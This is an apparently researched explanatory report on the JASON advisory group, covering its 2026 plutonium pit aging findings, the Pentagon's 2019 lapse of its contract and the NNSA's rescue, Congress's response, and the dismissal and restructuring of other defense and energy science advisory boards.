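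JASON expected the research program to deliver updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030 if it had enough money and attention. Much depends on a delayed set of instruments in Nevada for subcritical experiments, which the test-ban treaty still allows. One of them, an accelerator called Scorpius, will take X-ray images of the plutonium as it implodes. JASON wanted the experiments to begin by 2030 if possible and by 2035 at the latest. It also warned that some statistical analyses of old data were "multivariate, difficult, and risky" and needed rigorous outside review before officials relied on them.

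In the same sentence as the deadline for the experiments, JASON told the NNSA to prioritize "establishing pit production capabilities," which it said "may be needed to provide options to mitigate any future aging-related issues."

### Two readings of two pages

The NNSA argues that it has to expand production whatever the Jasons conclude about aging. Congress has required the agency to be able to make 80 pits a year, which its current facilities cannot do. The agency says in the draft environmental study, quoted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, that new production will also reduce the risks of aging and that many old pits "will have to be replaced with new ones in the coming years." It rejects relying only on the more than 15,000 existing pits because they are also aging and would not allow improved safety features. Slow construction adds to the NNSA's case, because a government that waited for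 clear signs of failure would then have to wait for a factory to be built. The agency expects to finish the Savannah River plant between late 2031 and mid-2035, and its own employees have doubted that schedule.

Critics see no such urgency in JASON's findings. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Spaulding said the new pits were for new warheads, not for repairing the existing stockpile. In *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (2026), he and Asplund later pointed out that JASON had dropped the urgent language of 2019. They wrote that the study does not support making 80 pits a year, "much less 205," the highest rate in the NNSA's draft. SRS Watch wanted the Savannah River project put on hold.

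Both sides claim more than the two pages justify. The NNSA can cite them in support of having a factory, but they do not show that many pits will need replacing soon, and JASON did not endorse any number of pits a year. A need for "options" might be met by a small production line that could grow, or by a large one if the military wants new warheads for other reasons. Those reasons are matters of policy, which JASON leaves to others.

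Some of the critics' claims are also too strong. Nuclear Watch New Mexico wrote that the study showed little or no change since 2006, but JASON reported aging effects that scientists had not seen then. SRS Watch wrote that pits can still last 100 years or more. JASON may well still think so, but its summary neither confirmed the old estimate nor gave a new one. SRS Watch also wrote that JASON had not made pit production a priority, but the sentence about experiments and production capabilities most naturally reads as making both priorities.

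*Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026), an article in the South Carolina newspaper The State, gave the NNSA's side more support. It reported that the study found the pits adequate but still recommended continuing with plans to produce new ones. That is close to the text, though recommending that the capability be built is weaker than endorsing the agency's particular plans. The full report might settle the argument if it includes estimates for individual weapons, but most people arguing about it cannot read it.

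### Candor and its cost

Some of the secrecy is clearly justified. An adversary would learn from a table of pit lifetimes by warhead which American weapons to doubt. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also kept such details secret. In November 2023 it gave the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee a secret briefing on how old the pits were and to what age the NNSA had confidence in them, then published a summary without the numbers. GAO asked the NNSA for comments on a draft and made changes where it thought them appropriate, but the NNSA did not own the review the way it owns JASON's reports.

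People may give less candid advice when they know that outsiders will read it. This is less of a concern with the Jasons, who have tenure and who criticized the NNSA's research in a public letter in 2019. Publicity is more likely to affect the sponsors, who told Finkbeiner that privacy made it easier to ask awkward questions. If all of JASON's reports became public, sponsors might never ask it some of those questions. That is a good reason to let agencies keep some unclassified advice private, at least until they have made the decision it concerns.

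But the reason hardly applies to the plutonium study. Congress ordered it, so the NNSA could not have avoided the question by declining to ask it. The summary was also written to be unclassified, and the agency had let the public read its counterparts in 2006 and 2019. The summary's release in August suggests that nothing in it was too sensitive to publish in July.

Withholding the summary hurt the public even though the delay was only four and a half months. People who commented on the NNSA's draft could not cite JASON's latest findings about one of the agency's main reasons for the program, because they received those findings 22 days after the comment deadline. Without the FOIA requests, they might have waited much longer. SRS Watch waited nearly three years for the NNSA's 2021 plan for research on pit aging and then received a copy that was 40 percent blacked out, according to Tri-Valley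 CAREs' *NNSA Delays Urgent Research on Plutonium Pit Aging*.

Withholding a report affects Congress differently, because committees can receive secret briefings. In the 2022 law, Congress required the NNSA to brief the defense committees every two years on the research and on JASON's assessment. But members need a text they can quote if they want to challenge an official in open session, as Senator Feinstein did with the 2009 summary. They also need outside experts to explain what the findings mean, which those experts can't do without a text to read.

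Owning a report also lets a sponsor publish the advice that suits it and withhold the rest. Officials could cite JASON's urgent 2019 call for manufacturing while the milder wording of 2026 was still redacted. There is no proof that the NNSA withheld the summary for this reason, and doing so helped the agency little. The redactions made the study look more damaging than it was, because they hid JASON's support for a production capability as well as its doubts about the urgency.

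Congress could have prevented the dispute by requiring the NNSA to publish an unclassified version of the study. The 2022 law that ordered the study specified a deadline and briefings but did not include this requirement.

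## Why did the Pentagon end JASON's contract in 2019, and what happened next?

The Pentagon's research office, which had sponsored JASON since the group broke with DARPA in 2002, let its umbrella contract run out in the spring of 2019. The office said this made economic sense. But when the NNSA offered to take over, the head of the office refused to sign a one-month extension that would have cost him nothing, and his reasons are still unknown. The NNSA, which later withheld JASON's plutonium findings in 2026, still kept the group going.

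### What ended

The contract ran from March 2014 to March 31, 2019. The Pentagon began preparing a five-year successor in November 2018, and MITRE submitted its bid in January. The Pentagon had promised an answer by March 16, according to *Trump's war on science*, a Reuters investigation republished in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. MITRE heard nothing until March 28, three days before the contract expired.

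That day Sharon Hilton, the Pentagon contracting officer, wrote to MITRE canceling the competition. She explained that the research office had expected to need multiple studies but now needed only one, so a new IDIQ contract "does not make economic sense at this time." The remaining study would be on electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radio.

Hilton also wrote that the Pentagon would not extend or replace the program management order, which covered JASON's overhead and was due to expire on April 30. The order for the electronic warfare study would include only the management needed for that study. She expected the work to take place around Washington, which would have separated the Jasons doing it from the colleagues who normally criticize drafts in La Jolla. She did not cancel the spring meeting but acknowledged that the decision would affect its agenda and purpose.

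In Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*, Pentagon spokeswoman Heather Babb said the research office "has not terminated its contract" with MITRE. This was literally true, since the contract was expiring rather than being terminated. But Babb confirmed that the office would have no active contract with MITRE for JASON after April 30. MITRE said it was ending its support for the program, as the letter instructed.

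With the letter, Hilton enclosed an amendment extending the period for placing orders under the old contract, presumably so that the Pentagon could order the electronic warfare study. In principle, other agencies might have used the extra time too. The extension is confusing because Babb told Defense News that the contract had expired at the end of March, and the official who explained the arrangement to Aftergood said the Pentagon was offering a single contract for a single study, which no other agency could use.

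JASON could not have survived on a single study of electronic warfare. A person who knew the program told Defense One that it was set up to produce 10 to 15 studies a year, and later contract records help explain why it needs so many. Federal Compass' *Program Management and Logistic Support to the JASON Program*, a database entry for the 2021 contract, lists $46 million in total commitments. A single order from April 2021, apparently the one for program management, accounts for $30.7 million. Individual studies cost much less. The 11 orders that agencies placed in June and early July 2022 came to about $2.8 million, and six of them were for $205,100 each. About two-thirds of the money therefore appears to pay for running the program, an expense that has to be spread across many studies.

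Seven agencies had asked JASON for 15 studies for the summer of 2019. The National Science Foundation wanted advice on protecting American research from foreign exploitation, and the NNSA needed the review of plutonium aging that Congress had requested. Most of the other studies were secret. All 15 were now in doubt because one Pentagon office had decided it needed only one study.

### Did the decision save money?

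The research office's argument for saving money was reasonable. If it really needed only one study, it had little reason to maintain a building in San Diego and a staff of administrators mainly for other agencies.

Ellen Williams, a University of Maryland physicist and JASON's incoming chair, called the Pentagon's reasoning "ridiculous." She pointed out that the Pentagon paid only for the studies it commissioned, while other agencies paid for their own. This is a good answer about the cost of studies, but it leaves open who paid the overhead. Congress later added money for JASON's overhead to the Pentagon's budget, which suggests that the Pentagon was expected to pay at least part of it.

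Sources disagree about who paid for the studies before 2019. Bloomberg Government attributes all of the contract's spending from fiscal year 2014 through 2018 to the Pentagon, which contradicts Williams's statement that sponsors paid for their own studies. Most likely, other agencies sent their money to the Pentagon, which then committed it under its own name. JASON's funding worked this way in 2001, when DARPA passed along other sponsors' money. The Pentagon also had no obvious reason to pay for the Census Bureau to plan its 2030 count. *NNSA Deciding What to Pay JASON in New Contract* (Leone 2019) put the contract's value in fiscal 2017 at about $6 million, including work for other agencies. Sponsors therefore probably did pay for their own studies, but the contract records do not show how they divided the overhead.

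Critics of the decision often cited JASON's low cost, which is weak evidence for keeping it because a small program can still waste money. POGO calculated that the Pentagon spent as much as JASON's annual $7 million every six minutes, and Defense One noted that the department was asking for $9 billion more for research and engineering than the year before.

The timing is harder to reconcile with the official explanation. The Pentagon had spent the winter soliciting bids for a contract that would cover many studies, and Hilton did not say what had changed. If the Pentagon had planned the cut to save money, it would also have given the other agencies time to make their own arrangements, but they had about a month before JASON's management order ran out.

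The best evidence that the Pentagon wasn't only trying to save money is that it refused a short extension when another agency offered to pay for the contract. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of the NNSA, decided in April that her agency would take over the contract if the Pentagon didn't want it. The government can take months to draw up a new contract, and she had about two weeks, so she asked the research office to extend the existing one by a month. Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, refused, even though the Jasons already had enough money to operate for that long and the office only had to approve the paperwork.

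This account comes from Jasons and an NNSA official, all of whom wanted the contract to continue, and Griffin declined to comment. But the Reuters reporters also reviewed emails and other correspondence, and when they asked Babb about the refusal, she did not deny it and said, "I have nothing more to provide." If the account is right, saving money might explain why Griffin didn't want a new contract, but not why he blocked a free extension of the old one.

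### Griffin's opinion of JASON

Griffin was an engineer whom President Trump had appointed the year before. Unnamed government officials told Inside Defense that he felt JASON was no longer worth funding and that the Pentagon would do better to get independent technical analysis elsewhere.

Others also had doubts. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, told Defense News that cutting off sensitive scientific expertise was "problematic." But she also asked who gave JASON its work, whether policymakers could use the results, and whether this was the best way to get such expertise. These are fair questions, but JASON would struggle to answer them because it keeps no formal record of what happens to its advice. A former intelligence official was harsher, saying that the only JASON study he or she had come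 across in more than a decade had findings that "didn't really represent reality." One study is a small sample, but seeing only one in that time suggests that JASON's reach was limited.

A low opinion of JASON would also explain how Griffin's office treated it. When MITRE and the Jasons asked for a meeting, a secretary told them to apply through an online form, and the office then rejected the request. Williams wrote again on April 8, stressing that continuing the program would cost the Defense Department nothing, and the office turned her down three days later.

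Still, an official who merely thinks an adviser is poor value has no obvious reason to stop other agencies from hiring it. Griffin may have thought JASON was a waste of money for the government as a whole. He may also have objected to keeping his office legally responsible for a program it had decided to leave. There is no direct evidence for either motive.

### The suspicion of hostility

Some of JASON's supporters suspected that Griffin wanted to get rid of a critic. He had played a central role in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for defenses against nuclear missiles, and he still advocated placing such defenses in space. Sixteen days before the letter, on March 12, the Pentagon created a Space Development Agency and put him in charge of it. JASON had long been skeptical of weapons in space, and people familiar with its plans said one of the summer's studies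 concerned space-based defense. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists said Griffin was frustrated by what he saw as "silly objections" to space-based missile defense.

This evidence is all circumstantial, and none of the people who suggested this motive could point to a document or an official involved in the decision. Some of the supporting examples are also weak. The Reuters investigation quotes a 2008 JASON report on high-frequency gravitational waves, in which the Jasons called one result "simply and grossly the wrong calculation." But an intelligence office had commissioned that report, and it dealt with speculative sensors, not missile defense. JASON's 2010 study of the Missile Defense Agency's work is more relevant, though it was nine years old by 2019. Griffin's office was still willing to commission a study from JASON, which would be odd if he wanted to silence the group,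 unless he expected it to collapse anyway.

A broader theory is that the Trump administration disliked outside advice in general. Aftergood saw the decision as part of a trend, and the day after Hilton's letter the government announced that it was abolishing two other boards, including the Navy's research committee. In June Trump ordered agencies to eliminate a third of their advisory committees by the end of September. The administration had also closed a Justice Department panel on forensic science whose work some prosecutors disliked, according to VOA's *Under Trump, Expert Advisory Panels on the Decline*, which carried more of the Reuters reporting.

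The trend explains JASON's case poorly. Trump issued his order more than two months after Griffin's office acted, and the order concerned formal advisory committees, while JASON worked under a contract. Gordon-Hagerty, also a Trump appointee, tried to save the group. Impatience with advisers also predated Trump. Robert Gates had cut several boards as defense secretary under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and a former defense official said Gates felt that senior officers lost too much time rebutting the boards' recommendations.

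JASON's leaders avoided blaming politics. Russell Hemley, the outgoing chair, told POGO that the group had enjoyed "remarkable stability" under every administration. He had good reason to be tactful because he needed a new sponsor from the same administration. Another Jason told POGO, "We're at a very delicate time."

The Pentagon most likely let the contract lapse because Griffin did not think JASON was worth the money. The unnamed officials gave this reason, and it is compatible with the official explanation. The refusal of the free month remains unexplained. It is also unclear whether anyone above Griffin approved the decision, or whether his office consulted the other sponsors first. Gordon-Hagerty's first public comments suggest that Griffin's office had not told the NNSA much.

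Other senior officials evidently disagreed with him. JASON's chair told Science magazine, in a remark quoted by Gizmodo, that there had been an "indication of intent at high levels" to extend the contract for a year, but nobody overruled Griffin. The Jasons had been able to appeal above DARPA to the research office in 2002, but in 2019 they were dealing with the research office itself. Few officials outranked its chief, and the department had only an acting secretary.

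### The NNSA's rescue

The decision became public on April 9, at a hearing of the House subcommittee that oversees nuclear weapons. Its chairman, Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat, asked Gordon-Hagerty whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" JASON's contract. She replied that she knew "something was going on" and had asked her staff to find out more. She praised JASON's reports and said the NNSA had studies under way with the group.

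After Griffin refused the extension, the NNSA found another way to keep JASON going. On April 25, five days before the management order expired, it published a notice that it intended to award MITRE a short-term contract without competition (G2Xchange, *Synopsis/Notice of Intent to Sole Source to MITRE Corporation*, 2019). The notice provided no money, but it persuaded MITRE to pay for the program itself until the contract was ready. MITRE could easily afford to, since its revenue in fiscal 2017 was more than $1.5 billion, with less than half a percent coming from JASON.

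The NNSA acted mainly to protect its own work. It wanted three studies, on plutonium aging, detecting nuclear detonations, and the cybersecurity of operating equipment. A spokesman told Defense News that the agency "cannot afford a contractual gap" in MITRE's services. But Leone reported in May that the agency had not decided how much to pay or whether to keep JASON after January 31, 2020.

The NNSA awarded the contract on June 6, in time for the summer study. According to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019), the contract was for eight months and applied only to the NNSA, unlike the Pentagon's. Defense News had reported in April that the new contract would mirror the old one.

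Later records fit the broader description better. Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support* classifies the contract as indefinite-delivery and shows that it grew to $12 million and lasted until March 30, 2021. The list of reports compiled by FAS shows that JASON's 2019 program also produced work for other agencies, including reports for the National Science Foundation in December 2019, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, in March 2020, and the Census Bureau that April. These sponsors may have sent their money through the NNSA or made separate arrangements. Either way, JASON kept its summer program and at least some of its other clients after losing the Pentagon contract.

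### One contract for seven agencies

JASON was vulnerable in 2019 because all seven of its sponsors depended on one office to keep the contract open. The sponsors had many questions for the group and were willing to pay for the answers. JASON's control over its membership did not protect it, because Griffin's office, unlike DARPA in 2002, did not try to appoint members. There is also no evidence that the office interfered with a finding.

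Letting a contract expire was also easier than canceling one. In 2019 the research office needed to take no new action by March 31. DARPA's demand in 2002 had given the Jasons a public cause, but it was harder for them to rally support against an administrative decision whose reasons they didn't know.

The Jasons also had little legal standing, because the contract was between the Pentagon and MITRE. MITRE had submitted a bid and wanted to continue, but it was poorly placed to contest the decision because it receives about $1.8 billion a year from the federal government, nearly all of it for other work.

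A second standing contract at another agency would have solved most of the problem, since sponsors could have switched to it. The NNSA had the money and wanted to help, but it still nearly failed because it had to create a contract from scratch in a few weeks. A second contract would have to be cheap to maintain, however, or the government would be paying twice for the same overhead. Congress instead required the Pentagon to keep a contract and to give notice before ending it.

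### What Congress required

On May 3 a bipartisan group from both chambers of Congress wrote to the acting defense secretary. They warned that canceling the contract would deprive several national security agencies of "sober and sound advice," according to FAS, and said that "a permanent solution must be found." They suggested three possible sponsors: Griffin's research office, another Pentagon office such as Acquisition and Sustainment (which oversees weapons buying and upkeep), or the NNSA. FAS said it would be pointless to force an uninterested office to remain the sponsor.

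The House's version of the annual defense authorization act included a provision on JASON that chose the Pentagon's Acquisition and Sustainment office to handle the contract. The Senate's version had no similar provision, but the Senate accepted the House's with changes, and it became section 222 of the final act. In Congress's *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790*, the negotiators wrote that they expected one agreement that could cover multiple studies and that other federal agencies could use, "similar to previous contracts." This restored the arrangement that Griffin's office had abandoned.

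*Congress Passes National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (Thomas, 2019) describes the law as requiring the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to maintain a contract with JASON. The Pentagon must also notify Congress 180 days before any decision to terminate it. Other provisions ordered JASON studies of electronic warfare (the one subject Griffin's office had still wanted) and of replacing the W78 (a warhead for land-based missiles). Trump signed the act on December 20, 2019.

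A legal mandate can protect an advisory body. In 2017, White House aides ordered an end to a panel of historians that advises the State Department on publishing diplomatic records. VOA reports that the administration backed down after the department pointed out that Congress had created the panel by law. Section 222 doesn't go quite as far, since it requires the Pentagon to have an arrangement with JASON but does not make JASON a government body.

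In 2019, MITRE had three days' warning that the contract would not be renewed, and 33 days before the management order ended. Had the 180-day notice requirement been in force, the NNSA could have drawn up its own contract, and Congress could have held hearings before the spring meeting. But the requirement does not give Congress a veto, and the Pentagon insisted in 2019 that letting a contract expire was not the same as terminating it. If the law makes the same distinction, an office could again let JASON's contract run out without warning anyone.

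The mandate also did not guarantee any money. The Pentagon requested no funding for JASON in its next budget request, for fiscal year 2021. The House added $3 million for overhead, and that year's authorization act included the money, FAS reported in December 2020. An authorization allows spending, but Congress must appropriate the money separately. The $3 million was also less than half of what JASON's one-year management order for 2026 could cost.

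The Pentagon was also slow to take JASON back. The NNSA announced in February 2020 that it planned to give the group more work by the end of April, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA to Contract for More JASON Work by April* (2020). It placed another order, for $1.9 million, that June. JASON therefore spent two summers on a contract that the NNSA had meant to last eight months. The second summer came after Congress had told the Pentagon to resume responsibility for the group.

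### The 2021 contract

The Pentagon finally opened a new competition in January 2021. According to a notice in SAM Daily (2021), only nonprofits and FFRDCs could bid, and the deadline was January 22. FAS dates the solicitation January 13, so bidders had about nine days, although the Pentagon had announced its plans in November. Only MITRE bid.

The new contract began as the NNSA's ended, and JASON's recent contracts line up as follows:

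| Office responsible | Period for orders | Committed to MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, Research and Engineering | March 2014 to March 2019 | $34.4 million |
| NNSA | June 2019 to March 2021 | $12 million |
| Pentagon, Acquisition and Sustainment | Early 2021 to August 2026 | $46.0 million by March 2026 |

The Pentagon's award announcement, which Defense Daily reproduces, lists Acquisition and Sustainment as the office that holds the current contract, and so does Federal Compass. HigherGov lists Research and Engineering, Griffin's old office. That would mean the Pentagon had disregarded the law, but it is almost certainly a labeling error. HigherGov's entry gives the funding office's code under the name of a larger office, which the Pentagon split in 2018 into Research and Engineering and Acquisition and Sustainment. The database seems to have matched the old code to the wrong successor.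 The contracting officers still belong to Washington Headquarters Services, as Hilton did.

The transfer removed JASON from the control of an office that didn't want it, but the group still answers to officials with a stake in its findings, because Acquisition and Sustainment is responsible for expensive weapons that a JASON report might criticize. Other agencies still depend on a single Pentagon office for access to JASON.

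### The contract runs out again

By early 2026 the contract was close to both its time limit and its spending limit. The period for placing orders was due to end on March 31, but the Pentagon extended it to August 27. The government had already committed all but about $1 million of the $47 million ceiling, and the management order that began on March 1 could by itself cost seven times the amount left.

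On March 10 the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, gave notice that it had to raise the contract's ceiling. GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026) reproduces the notice, which does not state the new ceiling. The increase had to be at least $5.3 million, because the orders already placed were worth up to $52.3 million. The increase was routine, but an umbrella contract can also stop an adviser's work by reaching its ceiling. Without the increase, agencies with money for summer studies might have been unable to spend it on JASON.

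In May the Pentagon began looking for an organization to manage JASON after August. Only federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and their university counterparts could compete, whereas in 2021 other nonprofits could too. The new manager would have to handle clearances for some of the government's most tightly restricted programs, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). Few organizations can do this. MITRE runs several FFRDCs and could presumably apply through one of them.

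The notice was a request for expressions of interest, due June 4. The competition for the contract had not yet begun. After that deadline, the Pentagon had 12 weeks to choose a manager and sign a contract before the ordering period ended. As of December 6, 2026, no successor contract appeared in the news or in readily searchable public records. One may have gone unnoticed, since an administrative contract of this size attracts little attention, or the Pentagon may have extended the old one again.

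JASON's position is better than in 2019 in two ways. In its May notice on HigherGov, the Pentagon said it wanted a follow-on contract and described the Jasons as "world-class scholars." The management order also runs until February 28, 2027, six months past the last known date for placing orders, according to HigherGov. MITRE can therefore keep the secure building open and help the Jasons finish their reports through the winter, when they need few new orders. The harder deadline comes in the spring, when sponsors must commit money for the summer's studies and will need an open contract to do so.

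## How have other science advisers to defense agencies fared?

On March 28, 2019, the Pentagon told MITRE it would not renew JASON's contract, and the next day it published a notice ending the Navy's 73-year-old science committee. Since then, defense secretaries of both parties have dismissed dozens of advisers, and the current one has also merged and created boards. The department had appointed most of the dismissed advisers itself, so it could remove them in a day, which no official can do to the Jasons.

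### Appointed committees

An agency that wants regular outside advice usually sets up a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The agency writes the charter and can appoint and remove members. A government employee approves the agenda and attends each meeting, so the agency influences the questions as well as the membership. The Energy Department's *Advisory Committee Charter* for its new science committee follows this pattern. The committee advises the director of the office whose programs it reviews, and its duties are "solely advisory in nature." Under a rule summarized by CustomsMobile, a committee ends after two years unless the agency renews it or Congress has set a different term.

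In return, the public can see much of what a committee does. The agency must announce meetings and open them unless it has a legal reason, such as secrecy, to close them. Congress also wrote in the act that the public should know each committee's "number, purpose, membership, activities, and cost." Members must represent a fair balance of views, and the appointing official must not improperly influence their advice. Under the act, members should therefore judge independently even though the client chose them.

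JASON almost certainly falls outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, although no ruling or regulation seems to exclude it by name. The act covers groups that an agency has "established" or "utilized," and the test in the *Code of Federal Regulations* is agency "management" or "control." The Jasons choose their own members and write their own findings, and the government supports them through a contract with MITRE. In 1990 Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's court held that the act did not apply to a similar panel of experts, which a private scientific organization had selected and managed under a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. JASON is even further from its clients' control than that panel was, because MITRE doesn't choose the Jasons either. If DARPA had succeeded in placing three members in JASON in 2002, the argument that JASON was a government committee would have been stronger.

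The National Academies, the private institution that has advised the government on science since the Civil War, had a longer legal fight over the act. In *Lombardo v. Handler* (1975), outsiders sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to attend the closed meetings of an Academy committee on vehicle emissions. The Academy won, but an appeals court ruled against it in a different case in 1997. Congress then exempted the Academies on the condition that they invite public comment on the people they choose, open the meetings at which they gather evidence, and publish their reports, except for material that the law allows agencies to withhold.

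Congress has set no such conditions for JASON, so its members can meet in private and keep their roster secret. An appointed board has to reveal its members even when its work is classified.

### The Navy's research committee

The Naval Research Advisory Committee began in 1946 alongside the Office of Naval Research. The office's *Naval Research Advisory Committee* still describes it as the senior scientific advisory group to the Navy's civilian and military leaders. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the committee was created by legislation, but that did not prevent its eventual abolition.

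A notice from the Department of Defense (2012) had already ended the committee's separate standing in October 2012, and the Navy made it a subcommittee of a panel that advised the secretary on policy. A Navy official told the Federation that this was a poor fit for the committee's technologists because they did not do policy. When the Navy decided to abolish the parent panel, the subcommittee ended too. The notice from the Department of Defense (2019) set April 1 as the closing date and gave no reason.

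Nobody has identified a report that offended the Navy. "They stay between the lines," the official said of the members. The committee may also have had few defenders who knew its recent work, since its latest public report, on unmanned systems, dated from 2017.

The closeness of the two dates in March 2019 is weak evidence that the decisions were connected. Thomas Modly, the under secretary of the Navy, had ordered the committee's closure on February 21, five weeks before Michael Griffin's office canceled the competition for JASON's contract. The decisions came from different officials, and there is no evidence that they coordinated, though both could reflect impatience with outside advice. That August the Pentagon ended another board, which had advised the Army Corps of Engineers on the environment. The Department of Defense's *Termination of the Chief of Engineers Environmental Advisory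 Board* (2019) gives no reason either, but President Trump had recently ordered agencies to eliminate a third of their committees.

The Navy's committee existed to advise the Navy, so no other agency had much reason to save it when the Navy lost interest. JASON, by contrast, had seven sponsors, and when one lost interest, another took over the group's contract.

### Replacing the members

Officials can also change a board's advice by replacing its members. In December 2020, weeks before leaving office, the Trump administration dismissed members of the Defense Business Board, which advises the Pentagon on management. Their replacements included Corey Lewandowski and David Bossie, who had helped run Trump's 2016 campaign. FAS had these appointments in mind when it praised JASON for choosing its own members.

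Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, then removed far more people. In a memo dated January 30, 2021, he suspended the department's advisory boards, ended the service of hundreds of members, and ordered a review of whether each board was worth keeping. His spokesman said Austin was concerned about how quickly the membership had recently changed. The Defense Business Board and the Defense Science Board, which had advised the Pentagon on technology since the 1950s, later resumed work with members he had approved.

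Austin's order applied equally to the boards, which made it harder to accuse him of targeting particular critics. But it interrupted the work of scientists who had nothing to do with the late appointments, and it gave the next secretary a precedent.

In the spring of 2025, Pete Hegseth used the same power to dismiss members of the Defense Science Board, the Defense Policy Board and other panels, saying the Pentagon needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes," according to Raw Story's *'Bold changes': Pete Hegseth ousts more top Pentagon advisors amid 'wholesale' shake-up*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. A spokesperson said the boards would continue with new members and that Hegseth might reappoint some of the old ones, Latin Times' *Hegseth Fires Pentagon Advisory Board Members* reported.

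He closed some other committees altogether, including the Pentagon's 74-year-old advisory committee on women in the services, which ended that September. The official reason, as summarized in PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Terminates Women in Services Advisory Committee* (2025), was that the committee had completed its mission.

An agency can also keep a committee but leave it without members. The Department of Homeland Security fired the members of many expert panels on the day of Trump's second inauguration. Bloomberg Government found that the department later formally ended three of the panels and left about a dozen empty. But it refilled its main advisory council, whose new members included Rudy Giuliani, Trump's former lawyer.

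Hegseth could not have dismissed the Jasons in the same way, because he had not appointed them. He could have withdrawn their security clearances or ended their contract, but either step would have been more conspicuous. Congress also now expects 180 days' notice of a decision to end the contract.

### Mergers and new boards

On January 29, 2026, the War Department (2026) announced that Hegseth had approved merging the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board to form a Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The department promised an end to the "alphabet-soup era of indecisive overlapping groups." MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that the department wanted a single source of guidance.

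The two boards did overlap, since both advised on subjects such as artificial intelligence, though the Science Board had more experience with weapons. The Innovation Board was only about ten years old and had drawn heavily on the technology industry. A single board can spare officials from reconciling two reports on the same question, but it also leaves them with no second opinion when the first is wrong. In *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026), Washington Technology doubted that reorganizing the advisers would achieve much while the administration was cutting the research they advise on.

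The Pentagon has also been appointing advisers. In July 2026 the Air Force named 14 people to its Scientific Advisory Board. Smith (2026) reported in *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* that the Air Force secretary nominated them and Hegseth approved them. They came from organizations including Iowa State University, Sandia National Laboratories, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the weapons maker RTX, and several had held senior posts at Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman.

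These members probably know more about building aircraft and satellites than most Jasons do, since JASON's tenure rule excludes many such people. But RTX sells to the Air Force, and an adviser on its payroll may hesitate to report an unwelcome finding. Because the names are public, outsiders can at least look for these conflicts.

In September the Pentagon announced a Homeland Defense Board with up to 20 members. Hegseth will chair it, with an assistant secretary as vice chair (Seck, 2026, *Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board*). Two more officials will have seats, along with a civilian and an officer from each military branch. If the branches are the five services within the department, insiders will fill 14 of the 20 seats, and Hegseth or his deputy will choose the rest.

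The department justified the board by arguing that its staff and "contracted studies" alone would not give senior leaders the "independent, and external peer review" they need. This is a good argument for outside advice, but it describes the board poorly, because the chairman is also the person the board advises and most of the members probably work for him. The board may help officials coordinate the military's domestic missions, but they could do that in an ordinary meeting. JASON produces contracted studies, and its reviewers are far more independent of the Pentagon than this board's members will be.

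A month later the Pentagon announced another committee, on the health and performance of troops. *Pentagon creates advisory council on human performance, health* (Kime, 2026) gives the committee's cost as $1.4 million and quotes the department calling it a "high-impact, low-cost mechanism."

### The Energy Department

Besides the NNSA, the Energy Department has an Office of Science that funds civilian research in physics, computing and other fields. Six committees, each covering one discipline, advised that office until August 2025. The fusion committee ended on August 8, according to the department.

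The Department of Energy replaced all six Office of Science advisory committees with a single committee, which it announced on September 30. Under Secretary Darío Gil said the new committee would connect the department with leaders from universities, industry and the national laboratories (Department of Energy, *DOE Establishes the Office of Science Advisory Committee*, 2025). The change came only weeks after the Senate confirmed Gil (McKenzie, *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees*, 2025).

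*DOE names 21 science advisers* (Bravender, 2026) reported in February that Gil picked the 21 members. The chair is Persis Drell, a Stanford physicist who once directed one of the department's laboratories. Her father, Sidney Drell, led JASON's 1995 study of nuclear testing. The committee took over the old committees' unfinished assignments but did not meet until the end of March, by which time they had waited more than seven months.

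Gil also sets the committee's questions. In a letter to Drell before the first meeting, Gil (2026) wrote that the committee would advise him and the office's director. *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, an April 2026 Nature analysis reprinted in Scientific American, reported that the committee's first tasks were to study priorities for artificial intelligence, quantum science and the department's research facilities. Drell said she wanted to protect basic science and also make progress on the administration's "strategic pillars".

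A single committee can compare proposals from different fields, such as a particle detector and a supercomputer, more easily than six committees that each want more money for their own field. But it will know less about each field, since 21 members divided evenly would give each of the old disciplines three or four experts. Juan Meza, a mathematician who served on the computing committee, asked how good the advice could be from people with "only passing knowledge" of some areas.

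In April 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five researchers who had challenged the scientific consensus on climate change to advise him on the subject. They worked without public notice or open meetings, and two advocacy groups sued. The department had to release emails in which its own reviewers called some of the researchers' findings "misleading." In January 2026, a court ruled that the department had broken the advisory committee law.

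Wright's group and JASON both worked in private, but Wright chose his own advisers. An official who handpicks a panel must follow the act's rules on openness and balance. JASON is exempt from those rules largely because its sponsors gave up the power to choose its members.

### Four kinds of adviser

Defense agencies can also get advice from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), whose permanent staff work mainly for the government, or from the National Academies, which assemble a new committee of volunteers for each study.

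| | JASON | Appointed board | FFRDC | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members? | The Jasons, if the government grants clearances | The agency, which can also remove them | The organization that runs the center hires its staff | The Academies, which invite public comment |
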